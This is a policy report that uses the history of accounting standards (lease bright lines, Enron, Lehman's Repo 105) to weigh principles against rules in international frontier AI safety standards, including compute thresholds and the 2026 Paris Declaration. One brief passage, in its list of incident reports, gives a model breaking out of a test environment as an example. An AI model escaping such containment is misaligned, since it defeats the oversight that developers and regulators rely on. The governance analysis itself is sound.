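# Principles versus rules in international standards for frontier AI safety, judged by the history of accounting standards

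## What an international standard does, and why accounting is compared with AI safety

Governments and AI companies want shared international safety standards for frontier AI, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability available. Whoever drafts these standards will have to choose, for each requirement, between a principle, which states an aim and leaves the company to decide how to meet it, and a rule, which states in advance which conduct complies. Accounting standard-setters have been making the same choice for about fifty years. Most large listed companies now report under either International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) or the accounting standards of the United States, known as US GAAP.

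Lease accounting shows the difference between a principle and a rule. An airline that leases an aircraft for most of the aircraft's working life is in much the same position as one that borrowed money and bought it, so accountants have to decide when a lease should appear in the accounts as a purchase with a debt attached. A principle would treat the lease as a purchase if it passes substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership to the company. A rule would treat it as a purchase if the present value of the payments is at least 90% of the asset's value. The older international standard on leases took roughly the first form, and the older US standard included the second among its tests. A numerical threshold that decides the treatment, like the 90% here, is called a bright line.

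*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) similarly pairs the principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with the rule that developers must evaluate these systems for dangerous capabilities by following a specified protocol. Under the principle, the developer has to work out what safety requires, and a regulator who disagrees has to argue the point. Both can check whether the developer followed the rule, but a developer could follow it exactly and still release a dangerous system if the protocol missed the danger. Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum, and they expect the right point on it to vary between requirements and change over time.

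### How accounting standards work

Financial statements are a company's published account of what it owns, owes and earns. *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), a brochure from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes four of them. The balance sheet lists the company's assets, liabilities and shareholders' equity on one date. Shareholders' equity is what would remain for the owners if the company sold everything and paid its debts. The income statement subtracts costs from sales to reach the profit or loss for a period. The cash flow statement tracks money moving in and out, and the fourth statement shows changes in shareholders' equity.

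Two companies with the same business can report different profits because some costs are estimates. Suppose two delivery firms each spend $1 million on vans and each earn $400,000 a year before counting the cost of the vans. Accountants spread that cost over the years in which the company uses the vans, which is called depreciation. The first firm expects the vans to last five years, so it charges $200,000 a year and reports a profit of $200,000. The second expects ten years, so it charges $100,000 and reports $300,000. The second firm looks 50% more profitable, though it has no more cash than the first and neither firm has lied. In its guide, the SEC tells investors to read the footnotes, where companies disclose the accounting policies that often demand management's "most difficult, subjective or complex judgments".

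Investors want comparability, the degree to which two companies in the same situation report the same thing. This is hard to define in practice. A rule that fixed the life of every van at five years would make the two firms' figures identical, but if the second firm runs its vans gently for ten years, the rule would hide a real difference. A principle that asked each firm for its best estimate would show that difference, but it would also let an optimistic manager report one that doesn't exist.

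Two boards write most of the standards relevant here. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes IFRS, belongs to the IFRS Foundation, a not-for-profit organisation founded in 2001 whose trustees answer to a monitoring board of public authorities. According to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), more than 140 jurisdictions use the standards, and the board takes its technical decisions in public meetings and consults on every proposal. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body whose standards the SEC recognises, writes most of US GAAP. Linda Mezon-Hutter, the IASB's vice chair, presents IFRS as principles-based in CalCPA's *The Future of IFRS and Global Accounting Standards*, a course for accountants. US GAAP is known as rules-based, although both sets of standards contain many principles and many rules.

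Enforcement, which means reviewing companies' conduct with the power to correct or punish it, falls to others and not to either board. Auditors, outside accountants whom the company hires and pays, examine its financial statements and give an opinion on whether they follow the standards. Securities regulators such as the SEC require listed companies to file reports and can demand corrections or bring cases, and courts hear disputes.

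The IFRS Foundation argues that this arrangement lets investors compare companies across borders, lowers the cost of raising money and saves governments the expense of setting their own standards. But the Foundation is an interested party, and whether shared standards have made accounts comparable is an empirical question.

### What a frontier AI safety standard could cover

Schuett and colleagues discuss nine safety practices for frontier developers. Some, such as labels for AI-generated material and controls on training data, are only marginally relevant to this report. Five kinds of practice recur in proposals for standards.

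- Capability tests measure whether a model can do dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. In red-teaming, a related exercise, testers play the attacker and try to make the model misbehave.
- Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering what goes in and out, and watching accounts for signs of abuse.
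- Protection of model weights means keeping thieves away from the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- Incident reports tell a government or other developers that something has gone seriously wrong, for instance that a model has broken out of a test environment.
- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks it tests for and what it does when they appear.

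In both accounting and AI safety, the company under scrutiny knows far more than anyone outside it. An investor cannot count the stock in every warehouse, and the public cannot rerun a developer's internal tests. Outsiders in both fields depend on the company's own reports, a common format for those reports, and an independent person who checks them. The two fields also share vocabulary. The governments and companies behind the Paris Declaration of November 2026 agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format to ensure comparability".

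The comparison between accounting and AI safety has limits. AI evaluators have no agreed unit for measuring danger in the way that accountants measure in money. A company also cannot recall stolen model weights as it can restate last year's accounts. Finally, several AI safety requirements govern what companies do, while accounting standards mainly govern what they report.

Standards also differ in who wants them. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, sort standards by the problem they address. Some make technologies fit together, as a shared rail gauge does, and others ease transactions between organisations. A third group deals with physical externalities such as pollution, where one party's conduct harms another, and a fourth with the effects of one country's laws on companies elsewhere. Companies adopt standards that make products fit together with little prompting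 because they benefit, but they usually adopt standards against physical externalities only under pressure from regulators or customers, or out of concern for their reputation.

A company that wants investors' money has its own reason to report in a form they trust. Frontier AI safety is closer to pollution, because many of the people a dangerous model could hurt have never dealt with its developer. Accounting's successes are therefore weaker evidence about AI than its failures. If companies with good commercial reasons to report in comparable ways still did not, AI developers with weaker reasons are unlikely to do better on their own.

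### Standards, laws and voluntary commitments

The same sentence can appear in a standard, a law and a company's promise, but the consequences of ignoring it will differ. Roberts and Ziosi use the definition given by the ISO and the IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, in which a standard is a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard binds nobody by itself, whereas a law binds because a state enacts and enforces it. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or government that has no legal force. In September 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary accord that they described as "morally binding", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

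The categories overlap. As Roberts and Ziosi explain, a government can make a voluntary standard obligatory by citing it in legislation. The European Union's approach is milder. Under its AI Act, which regulates AI across the bloc, a company that follows the relevant European standards is presumed to comply with the law. Many of those standards derive from ISO and IEC texts. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, but allow exceptions where a country finds the standard ineffective or inappropriate for its aims.

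Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who told them that uptake of international AI standards was low, partly because industry groups and government institutes were issuing overlapping documents. The interviews focused on fairness in language models, so they bear only indirectly on catastrophic risk. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should handle well-established issues and leave the newest technical questions to faster institutions that work with them.

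Countries can reach a common standard through adoption or convergence. A jurisdiction adopts an international standard when it makes the standard binding on its own companies, as the European Union did when it required listed companies to use IFRS in their group accounts. Convergence means rewriting two sets of standards so that their requirements become the same or nearly the same, while each side keeps its own text and board. The United States attempted convergence and did not adopt IFRS for its own companies. The IFRS Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards by jurisdiction* profiles 170 jurisdictions, including the United States, so having a profile does not show that a jurisdiction has adopted IFRS.

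### The calls of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement on frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signers: Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The count had reached 21 a day later, when the Dutch government published the text, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

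The statement consists of requests and binds its signers to very little. They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards and to share reports of serious safety incidents. They ask members of the United Nations to do more through existing mechanisms and to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Coordinating standards between governments is close to convergence. An institution that sets them would be more like the IASB, and each state would have to decide whether to adopt its standards. The signers gave no numbers for the capability thresholds,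 although the term suggests bright lines.

The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Companies signed it alongside governments, and the signers did make promises, which the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full. Policy makers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. The framework is to give particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control over AI systems.

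Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to put in place mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. The signers promise to share information about incidents and build early warning systems, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents. Policy makers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

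One promise especially relevant to the comparison with accounting is the signers' commitment to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. Each state therefore still chooses which standards count, and two signers could keep the promise under quite different requirements.

Published versions of the declaration already differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), four civil society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and notes that the list remains open. The Dutch version, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*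 (2026) include verification among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian text does not. This difference may be an editing slip, but it is a small example of how a common text can change when each government publishes its own copy.

The United States and China signed neither document, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Google and Meta also stayed out. Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and quotes the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that it lacks teeth.

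### From text to practice

A standard has to pass through several steps before it changes what companies do, and each step can undo the one before. Suppose a standard required developers to report serious safety incidents promptly. The wording determines how much developers may judge for themselves, since "promptly" is a principle and "within 72 hours" is a rule. If two powers already have their own versions, their officials must then draft a joint one, and they may settle on a vague phrase because neither will give up its own deadline.

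Next, each country decides whether to adopt the standard. It may leave out the part on models that a company uses only internally. Such an omission or change, whether by a country or a company, is called a carve-out. Those who adopt the whole text still have to interpret it, and one regulator may take "serious" to mean that someone was harmed while another also counts near misses. Interpretations particular to one country or company are called local readings, and accounting has many of them. Regulators then enforce the standard, and the same requirement works differently if one regulator checks compliance against server logs while another trusts companies to comply. The final test is comparability, which means that two developers that suffer the same incident in different countries file the same report.

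## How specific wording changes who decides, and how companies respond

A requirement to report safety incidents "within 72 hours" differs from a requirement to report them "promptly" mainly in who decides how fast is fast enough. The drafters of the 72-hour rule decide before any incident happens, and a regulator can check compliance by comparing two timestamps. Under "promptly", the developer decides during the incident, and a regulator or court may decide again afterwards, perhaps concluding that three days was too slow for stolen model weights but fast enough for a minor fault.

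The legal scholar Louis Kaplow built an economic theory on this difference in timing in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which uses the lawyers' term "standard" for a principle. Kaplow calls a law a rule if lawmakers give it content before people act, and a standard if a judge or official gives it content afterwards. He keeps this separate from how detailed the law is. A rule can be as short as "72 hours" or set forty deadlines for forty kinds of incident, and a principle can start as one word and acquire elaborate tests as courts apply it.

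According to Schuett and colleagues, rules are easy to check, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking, in which staff complete the listed steps without asking whether the system is safe. Principles survive changes in technology better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which conduct would serve the aim, but they give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues also separate the question of how specific a requirement should be from the question of who should specify it. A law could state a principle while a regulator, a standards body or the developer writes the details.

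### When a rule is worth the cost of writing it

Writing a good rule takes work. Somebody has to find out what usually happens, anticipate unusual cases and choose a number. Kaplow argues that this work is worth doing if the rule will apply often, because it spares everyone who later has to interpret the law or enforce it. As a simplification, a rule is cheaper than a principle when

D < n × s

where D is the extra cost of drafting the rule, n is the number of cases, and s is the saving in interpretation and enforcement on each case.

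Suppose, using invented figures, that a principle costs $1 million to draft and a rule costs $10 million, so the difference, D, is $9 million. Working out what the principle requires in each case, and arguing about it with the regulator, costs $500,000. Applying the rule costs $50,000, so the saving per case, s, is $450,000. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 20 cases.

This assumes that people argue every case from scratch. In many legal systems the first decision guides later ones, so the principle gradually comes to work much like a rule. If a binding first decision cuts the cost of each later case to $50,000, a single jurisdiction pays to work out what the principle requires only once, while thirty jurisdictions interpreting it separately would each have to pay for that work.

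| Situation | Total cost with a principle | Total cost with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cases, each argued from scratch | $3.5 million | $10.25 million |
| 100 cases, each argued from scratch | $51 million | $15 million |
| 100 cases in one jurisdiction, where the first decision binds | $6.45 million | $15 million |
| 100 cases in 30 jurisdictions, where the first decision binds only locally | $19.5 million | $15 million |

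An international standard therefore has a reason to be specific that a national one lacks, because n, the number of times someone has to work out the meaning afresh, is larger. The thirty jurisdictions may also reach thirty different meanings, which the formula leaves out. On the other hand, thirty governments will spend more than one would to agree on a number. If joint negotiation doubled D to $18 million, the rule would save money only when more than 40 jurisdictions were interpreting the principle separately.

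A rule also has to last long enough to recover its drafting cost. If each case needs fresh argument and eight cases arise a year, the rule in this example takes two and a half years to break even. Drafters who expect the technology to change within two years would do better with a principle, unless they can write the rule more cheaply. By this measure, frontier AI's small number of developers and fast-changing technology count against rules, while the number of separate national regulators counts in their favour.

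Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily learn than a principle whose content is settled only after they have acted. But the simple formula rests on the assumption that companies will respond to a rule as its drafters hoped, and there is plenty of evidence from accounting that many do not.

### Bright lines, exceptions and guidance

In 2002, after a series of corporate accounting scandals, the United States Congress told SEC staff to study whether the country should move to principles-based accounting. Their July 2003 report describes three features that make a standard rule-like: bright lines, exceptions, and long, detailed guidance on applying it.

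Each device tends to create a need for the others. The US standard on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) excluded nine kinds of contract. Companies needed to know exactly where those exceptions began and ended, and a special group produced 15 pieces of guidance on that question alone. In all, the guidance on derivatives ran to more than 800 pages. The rules on leases took up 16 FASB statements and interpretations, nine technical bulletins and more than 30 decisions of a task force on emerging issues. For sales of real estate, the down payment that let a seller book the whole profit at once was 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%, depending on the type of property.

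The staff's main example is the accounting for mergers. Until 2001 a US company that bought another could use one of two methods. Under the purchase method it recorded the acquired business at the price it had paid. Under the pooling method it added the two companies' existing book values together, as though they had always been one company. Pooling was available only to deals that met 12 criteria, most of them bright lines. For example, the buyer had to acquire at least 90% of the other company through an exchange of shares, so a deal at 89% could not qualify. Issuing a single restricted share to an employee at the wrong time could also disqualify a deal.

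The difference mattered because pooling made later profits look larger. In the staff's illustration, company A pays $1,000 in shares for company B, whose books show net assets of $400. B earns $300 in the following year. Under pooling, A reports that $300. Under the purchase method, A must charge the extra $600 it paid against profits at $100 a year for six years, so it reports $200. B produces the same cash in both cases. Companies went to considerable trouble and expense to meet the 12 criteria, and their questions about borderline deals led to still more guidance.

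Supporters of rules argue that they make accounts comparable, since everyone applies the same test. The SEC's staff call this comparability illusory, because nearly identical deals on either side of a bright line get very different treatment. They also doubt that rules remove judgement. An accountant with 800 pages of guidance still has to judge which exception applies, which means interpreting the text instead of assessing the transaction.

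Drafters still had reasons to write such standards. *Explaining Rules-Based Characteristics in U.S. GAAP* (Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, 2016) tested five theories of why US standards acquire rule-like features, including the fear of lawsuits, the wish to restrain opportunistic managers, and the complexity of the transactions. Companies and auditors also often ask for rules, because an accountant who has followed one is harder to criticise.

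### The SEC staff's middle course

The staff rejected both extremes. They used the term "principles-only" for standards that state an aim with little or no guidance on meeting it. For example, US standards for years required companies to record a loss when a long-lived asset such as a factory had become "impaired", but did not specify how to decide whether it had. Companies could reasonably reach different answers, so investors could not compare the results.

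The staff recommended "objectives-oriented" standards. Such a standard states its accounting objective and derives it from a common conceptual framework. It has few or no exceptions, no bright lines, and enough guidance for accountants to apply it consistently. Managers then become responsible for meeting the objective, and auditors for reporting whether they have. The staff argued that a well-made standard of this kind might require less judgement than a rule-based one, because accountants would work towards one clear aim instead of having to reconcile conflicting exceptions.

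They did not regard IFRS as the model, because they thought some of the international standards were really rules and others were too general to apply reliably. They also saw an advantage in objectives, since two boards can agree on a principle sooner than on a detailed rule.

The proposal is weak on how much guidance a standard should include. The staff asked for an amount appropriate to the kind of transaction, but drafters disagree about what is appropriate. The staff also had little evidence that the approach would work. They described their study as conceptual and wrote that no direct empirical test was possible before the United States adopted the approach.

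### Staying on the right side of a line

The old US lease standard shows how little a company might need to change to get the accounting treatment it wanted. A lease went on the balance sheet as an asset with a matching debt if it met any one of four tests. Two tests were whether the company would own the asset at the end of the lease and whether it could buy the asset at a bargain price. The other two were the 90% test on the present value of the payments, meaning what they are worth today after allowing for interest, and whether the lease ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life.

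For example, an airline might have $100 million of shareholders' equity and $100 million of debt, and lease an aircraft worth $100 million. If the lease payments have a present value of $90 million, the airline records an extra $90 million of debt, and its total debt rises to 1.9 times its equity. If its lawyers reduce the present value by $100,000, to $89.9 million, and the lease meets none of the other three tests, the airline records no debt for the aircraft. Its debt then stays equal to its equity, and investors can find the commitment only in the footnotes.

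Imhoff and Thomas found in a 1988 study that companies with many balance-sheet leases before the US standard took effect then cut those leases sharply and took on more leases that stayed off the balance sheet (summarised in Hunter, Rose and colleagues, *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*).

Under the old international standard, a lease that ran for "the major part" of the asset's life showed one sign of transferring substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership. Under that wording, an accountant had no reason to treat 89.9% and 90% differently, and an airline gained nothing by trimming $100,000. But accountants could disagree about what "the major part" meant. Hunter and colleagues asked finance professionals to put a minimum percentage on it. Those who had just classified a lease under this wording answered 63% on average, and only 26 of the 67 gave a figure between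 70% and 80%. The US and international boards replaced both lease standards in 2016.

Large companies often create special-purpose entities, separate companies with one narrow job such as holding a single investment. Under US practice in the 1990s, a company could leave such an entity's debts out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. The other 97% could be borrowed, even if the sponsoring company guaranteed much of the debt. Enron, the energy trading company that collapsed in 2001, used this 3% threshold.

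In 1997 Enron set up an entity called Chewco to buy out a partner in one of its investment ventures. Chewco needed 3% outside equity, or about $11 million. More than half of the supposed equity was backed by cash collateral from the venture, so the outside investor had far less than 3% at risk. Enron admitted this in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy weeks later. Its restated accounts showed more than $500 million of additional debt in every year from 1997 to 2000.

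The 3% rule let companies hide large debts by bringing in a small amount of outside money, so people usually, and fairly, treat the story as a case against bright lines. But the rule also helped to expose Enron, because once investigators had traced the collateral, they could show with arithmetic that Chewco had failed the test. Under a principle such as "include every entity that you control", Enron would have had a weaker excuse for most of its entities, but its accountants would have had more room to argue about any particular one.

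Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, treated an example in a US accounting standard as a threshold. Banks borrow heavily through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over securities for cash and promise to buy them back a few days later. This is a loan in substance, and accountants normally record it as one. The US standard let a bank record a sale instead if it had given up effective control of the securities. That depended partly on whether the bank had received enough cash to replace substantially all of the securities if the other side failed to return them. The guidance gave cash worth 98% of the securities as an example in which the bank clearly kept control.

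Under its Repo 105 arrangement, Lehman handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash, so the cash covered about 95% of their value. Lehman reasoned that this fell short of "substantially all" and recorded a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of the quarter, published a balance sheet that showed less borrowing, and then borrowed again to buy the securities back. At the end of the second quarter of 2008, the arrangement kept about $50 billion off its books. "Substantially all" was a principle, and the 98% figure was only an illustration of it. An objectives-oriented standard needs illustrations too, so its drafters cannot rule out this response just by leaving out percentage tests.

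### What studies of managers, auditors and lawsuits found

Enron and Lehman are extreme cases that became famous because the companies failed. Researchers have studied how ordinary managers respond to precise and imprecise wording.

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest audit firms. The auditors recalled 515 cases in which they believed a client had tried to manage earnings, meaning to steer reported profit towards a desired figure. When a standard was precise, managers tended to restructure the transaction to get the accounting treatment they wanted, but when it was imprecise, they tended to leave the transaction alone and make a convenient judgement about it. Auditors were less likely to require a correction when managers matched their method to the standard's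 wording in this way. Overall, they required corrections in 44% of the attempts.

This evidence suggests that neither kind of wording stops managers from trying, and that the wording mostly affects how they try. The survey covers only one firm, and only the attempts that its auditors noticed and remembered, so it would miss the most successful ones.

Experiments avoid that problem by giving everybody the same transaction. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to report a lease, some under the 75% test and others under "the major part". Of the 47 executives given "the major part", 85% put the lease on the balance sheet. The 49 given the 75% test split 61% to 39%, and they reported more aggressively, meaning they were more willing to keep the lease off. The executives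 given the principle also agreed with each other more, contrary to the usual argument that rules produce uniformity. Under the 75% test, executives were less aggressive when the company had a strong audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts.

Agoglia and colleagues attribute the result to the need for justification. A finance chief who has stayed below a 75% limit can point to the number if a regulator complains, but one who has decided that 74% of an aircraft's life is not "the major part" of it has to defend that opinion, possibly to a hostile reader. Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017) describes the participants as US-based executives and suggests that fear of litigation may restrain people under looser lease standards. The United States has an active securities regulator and many shareholder lawsuits, so the result may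 not carry over to places where nobody is likely to ask for a justification.

Hunter and colleagues tested how far the result depends on the managers' own incentives. They recruited 135 finance professionals, 59 from the United States and 76 from Bangladesh, where standards follow IFRS. Each played the controller of a company that was about to narrowly miss analysts' profit forecasts. Keeping a lease off the balance sheet would close the gap. The lease ran for seven years with an option to renew for an eighth, and participants first had to judge whether the renewal price was low enough for the eighth year to count as part of the lease. Even the group with the 75% test therefore had to use judgement. Participants rated their decision from 1 (definitely off the balance sheet) to 10 (definitely on it).

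Half of the design repeated the earlier conditions, in which executives held company shares they could sell at any time. In the other half, they could not sell for at least five years. With the looser wording, the average answer was 6.9 when executives could sell at once and 5.1 when they had to wait. With the 75% test, the average was 0.8 higher when they had to wait, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Under long-term incentives, the rule produced more cautious reporting than the principle did.

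This is surprising because people usually recommend long-term pay as a cure for manipulation. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers with a long horizon still want to keep debt off the balance sheet, but feel freer to use the principle's flexibility because auditors and regulators mostly look for attempts to raise this year's profit. The data only partly support this explanation. Participants' concern for the economic substance of the lease accounted for some of the difference, but Hunter and colleagues found no sign that fear of second-guessing by regulators did. Agoglia and colleagues had found evidence for both.

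Hunter and colleagues describe another experiment, this one outside accounting. Peytcheva (2018) asked people whether a picture showed a duck or a rabbit and paid them more for answering "rabbit". Some had rules for classifying it and others had principles. When the picture was clear, the wording made no difference. When it was ambiguous, people with principles were less likely than people with rules to give the better-paid answer.

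Lawsuits offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Some commentators expected detailed rules to protect companies by letting them show that they had complied. Others expected the reverse, because each rule gives the plaintiff's lawyers something definite to prove. *Rules-based accounting standards and litigation* (Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, 2012) compared these claims. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation*, the paper examined 353 investor class actions filed between 1996 and 2005, including 189 in which the company had restated its earnings. Investors sued less often over rule-based standards, but once they had sued, the type of standard made no difference to the outcome.

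Part of the finding fits the justification argument. Managers are right to think that a rule offers some protection, and so right to be more careful without one. But *Fair Value Accounting Standards and Securities Litigation*, a later study by Ashraf, Donelson and colleagues, complicates this. It found that standards requiring companies to estimate what an asset would sell for today carry a relatively low risk of lawsuits, even though they call for a great deal of judgement.

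Folsom, Hribar and colleagues (2017), in *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes*, scored US accounting standards by how far they rely on principles, then compared companies that depend on different standards. They found that earnings were more informative to investors when companies relied more on principles-based standards. This fits the SEC staff's view that managers know things about their business that detailed rules prevent them from showing.

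It is hard to score how rule-based a standard is. Folsom and colleagues place the US standard on the cost of retiring assets, such as dismantling an oil rig, among the heavily rule-based ones, but in 2003 the SEC's staff had said the standard on that subject came close to their ideal. The category that Folsom and colleagues scored also covers environmental clean-up, which may explain some of the difference. Comparing companies is also difficult because standards did not get their wording at random. If drafters write more rules for complicated transactions, as one theory tested by Donelson and colleagues holds, then the comparison partly measures how complicated each company's business is. The experiments avoid this problem by changing only the wording, but they use hypothetical leases and have no real consequences.

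These results are less contradictory than they seem, because several depend on whether managers expect to be challenged. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which a regulator can set one benchmark for all projects or let it vary by project. Varying benchmarks give investors more relevant information and lead to better investment, but they are harder to enforce, and the case for them depends on how large the penalties are. The evidence that principles restrain managers comes largely from people who had reason to fear a challenge, so it is weak evidence of what they would do without one.

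### Training computation as a bright line

The training-computation threshold is the closest equivalent in AI regulation to the 90% lease test. Developers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and lawmakers can write a number into law. The EU AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 operations for treating general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26.

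Schuett and colleagues explain why lawmakers chose computation thresholds. Some duties begin before or during training, so developers need to know by then whether a law applies to them. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists, because capabilities can appear unexpectedly, but a developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use. Computation is only a proxy for capability, though, and capability is only a proxy for risk, so a threshold can fail at either step. A model trained with enormous computation to forecast the weather might be highly capable but harmless, while a much smaller one trained on virology data could be dangerous.

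Developers can also arrange their training to stay below the threshold, as airlines did with leases. One that planned to use 1.01 × 10^25 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^24 and lose very little capability. It could also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on some of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the computation. Regulators would then have to decide whether the computation behind those outputs counts towards the small model's total, and how to treat a developer that buys an existing model and trains it further. Each decision would add guidance and may create another boundary for developers to work around, much as the exceptions in the derivatives standard did.

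Unlike the lease test, a computation threshold can also fail when nobody is trying to avoid it. Ninety per cent of an aircraft's value means the same from one decade to the next, but the capability that 10^25 operations can produce keeps rising as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of capability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today is well above the European line. In three years a developer could train its equal with 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, and the law would not apply to it. Meanwhile, computation becomes cheaper, so more developers of unremarkable models cross the line. A fixed threshold can therefore exclude a growing number of dangerous models while covering a growing number of harmless ones.

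The computation threshold is more defensible than the lease test in one respect. The 90% figure determined how a company reported a lease, with no further review. Schuett and colleagues describe computation thresholds as an initial filter, after which a developer above the line must carry out an extensive risk assessment that determines whether it faces further requirements. A dangerous model below the line may get no assessment, which is a much worse mistake than assessing a harmless model above it, so a cautious regulator would set the threshold low and accept some unnecessary assessments.

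But the number has to change as the technology does, and Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to adjust it over time. Kaplow argues that the work of drafting a rule is worthwhile only if the rule applies to many cases, and each revision repeats some of that work. If thirty governments must agree to a revision, the old number may stay in force long after it has stopped tracking risk.

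## How specific today's frontier AI safety texts are

The main frontier AI safety texts written since 2023 give exact numbers for who must comply and how quickly they must report, but use open-ended wording for how much danger is too much. Training-computation thresholds determine which developers a law covers. A developer above the threshold still makes most of the important decisions itself.

### Which texts were in force in December 2026

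Most of these texts are not binding. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, published in October 2023, lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets these requirements.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, four more had joined and twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives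 from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign it. Signers may rely on the code to show that they meet those duties. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk.

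Three American states have passed frontier AI safety laws, but only California's is in force as of December 2026. That law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but its duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start only in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

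### Who decides how much risk is too much

None of these texts sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model. The Hiroshima code is close to a pure principle. Its first action is to "take appropriate measures throughout the development of advanced AI systems" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks, and the company decides which measures are appropriate.

The Seoul signers went further and promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". If they cannot keep risks below those thresholds, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That consequence is as strict as any rule, but each company sets the threshold that triggers it. This would be like requiring every airline to record its large leases as debt but letting each airline choose the percentage at which a lease counts as large.

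Suppose two developers have equally capable models, which can help a biology graduate make a dangerous pathogen but are of little use to a novice. One developer has set its threshold at help for graduates, so it must add safeguards or stop. The other has set its threshold at help for novices, so it can release its model as it is without breaking its promise.

The EU code narrows this choice. A signer must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. It then decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" and may go ahead only if it is. The code also illustrates some of its open terms. Evaluators must have "adequate" time to test a model, for instance, and the code suggests 20 business days as an example. A developer that allows exactly 20 days can easily defend its choice, even if the model's new abilities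 would take 40 days to test properly. Lehman Brothers used the 98% example in the accounting standard it followed in much the same way.

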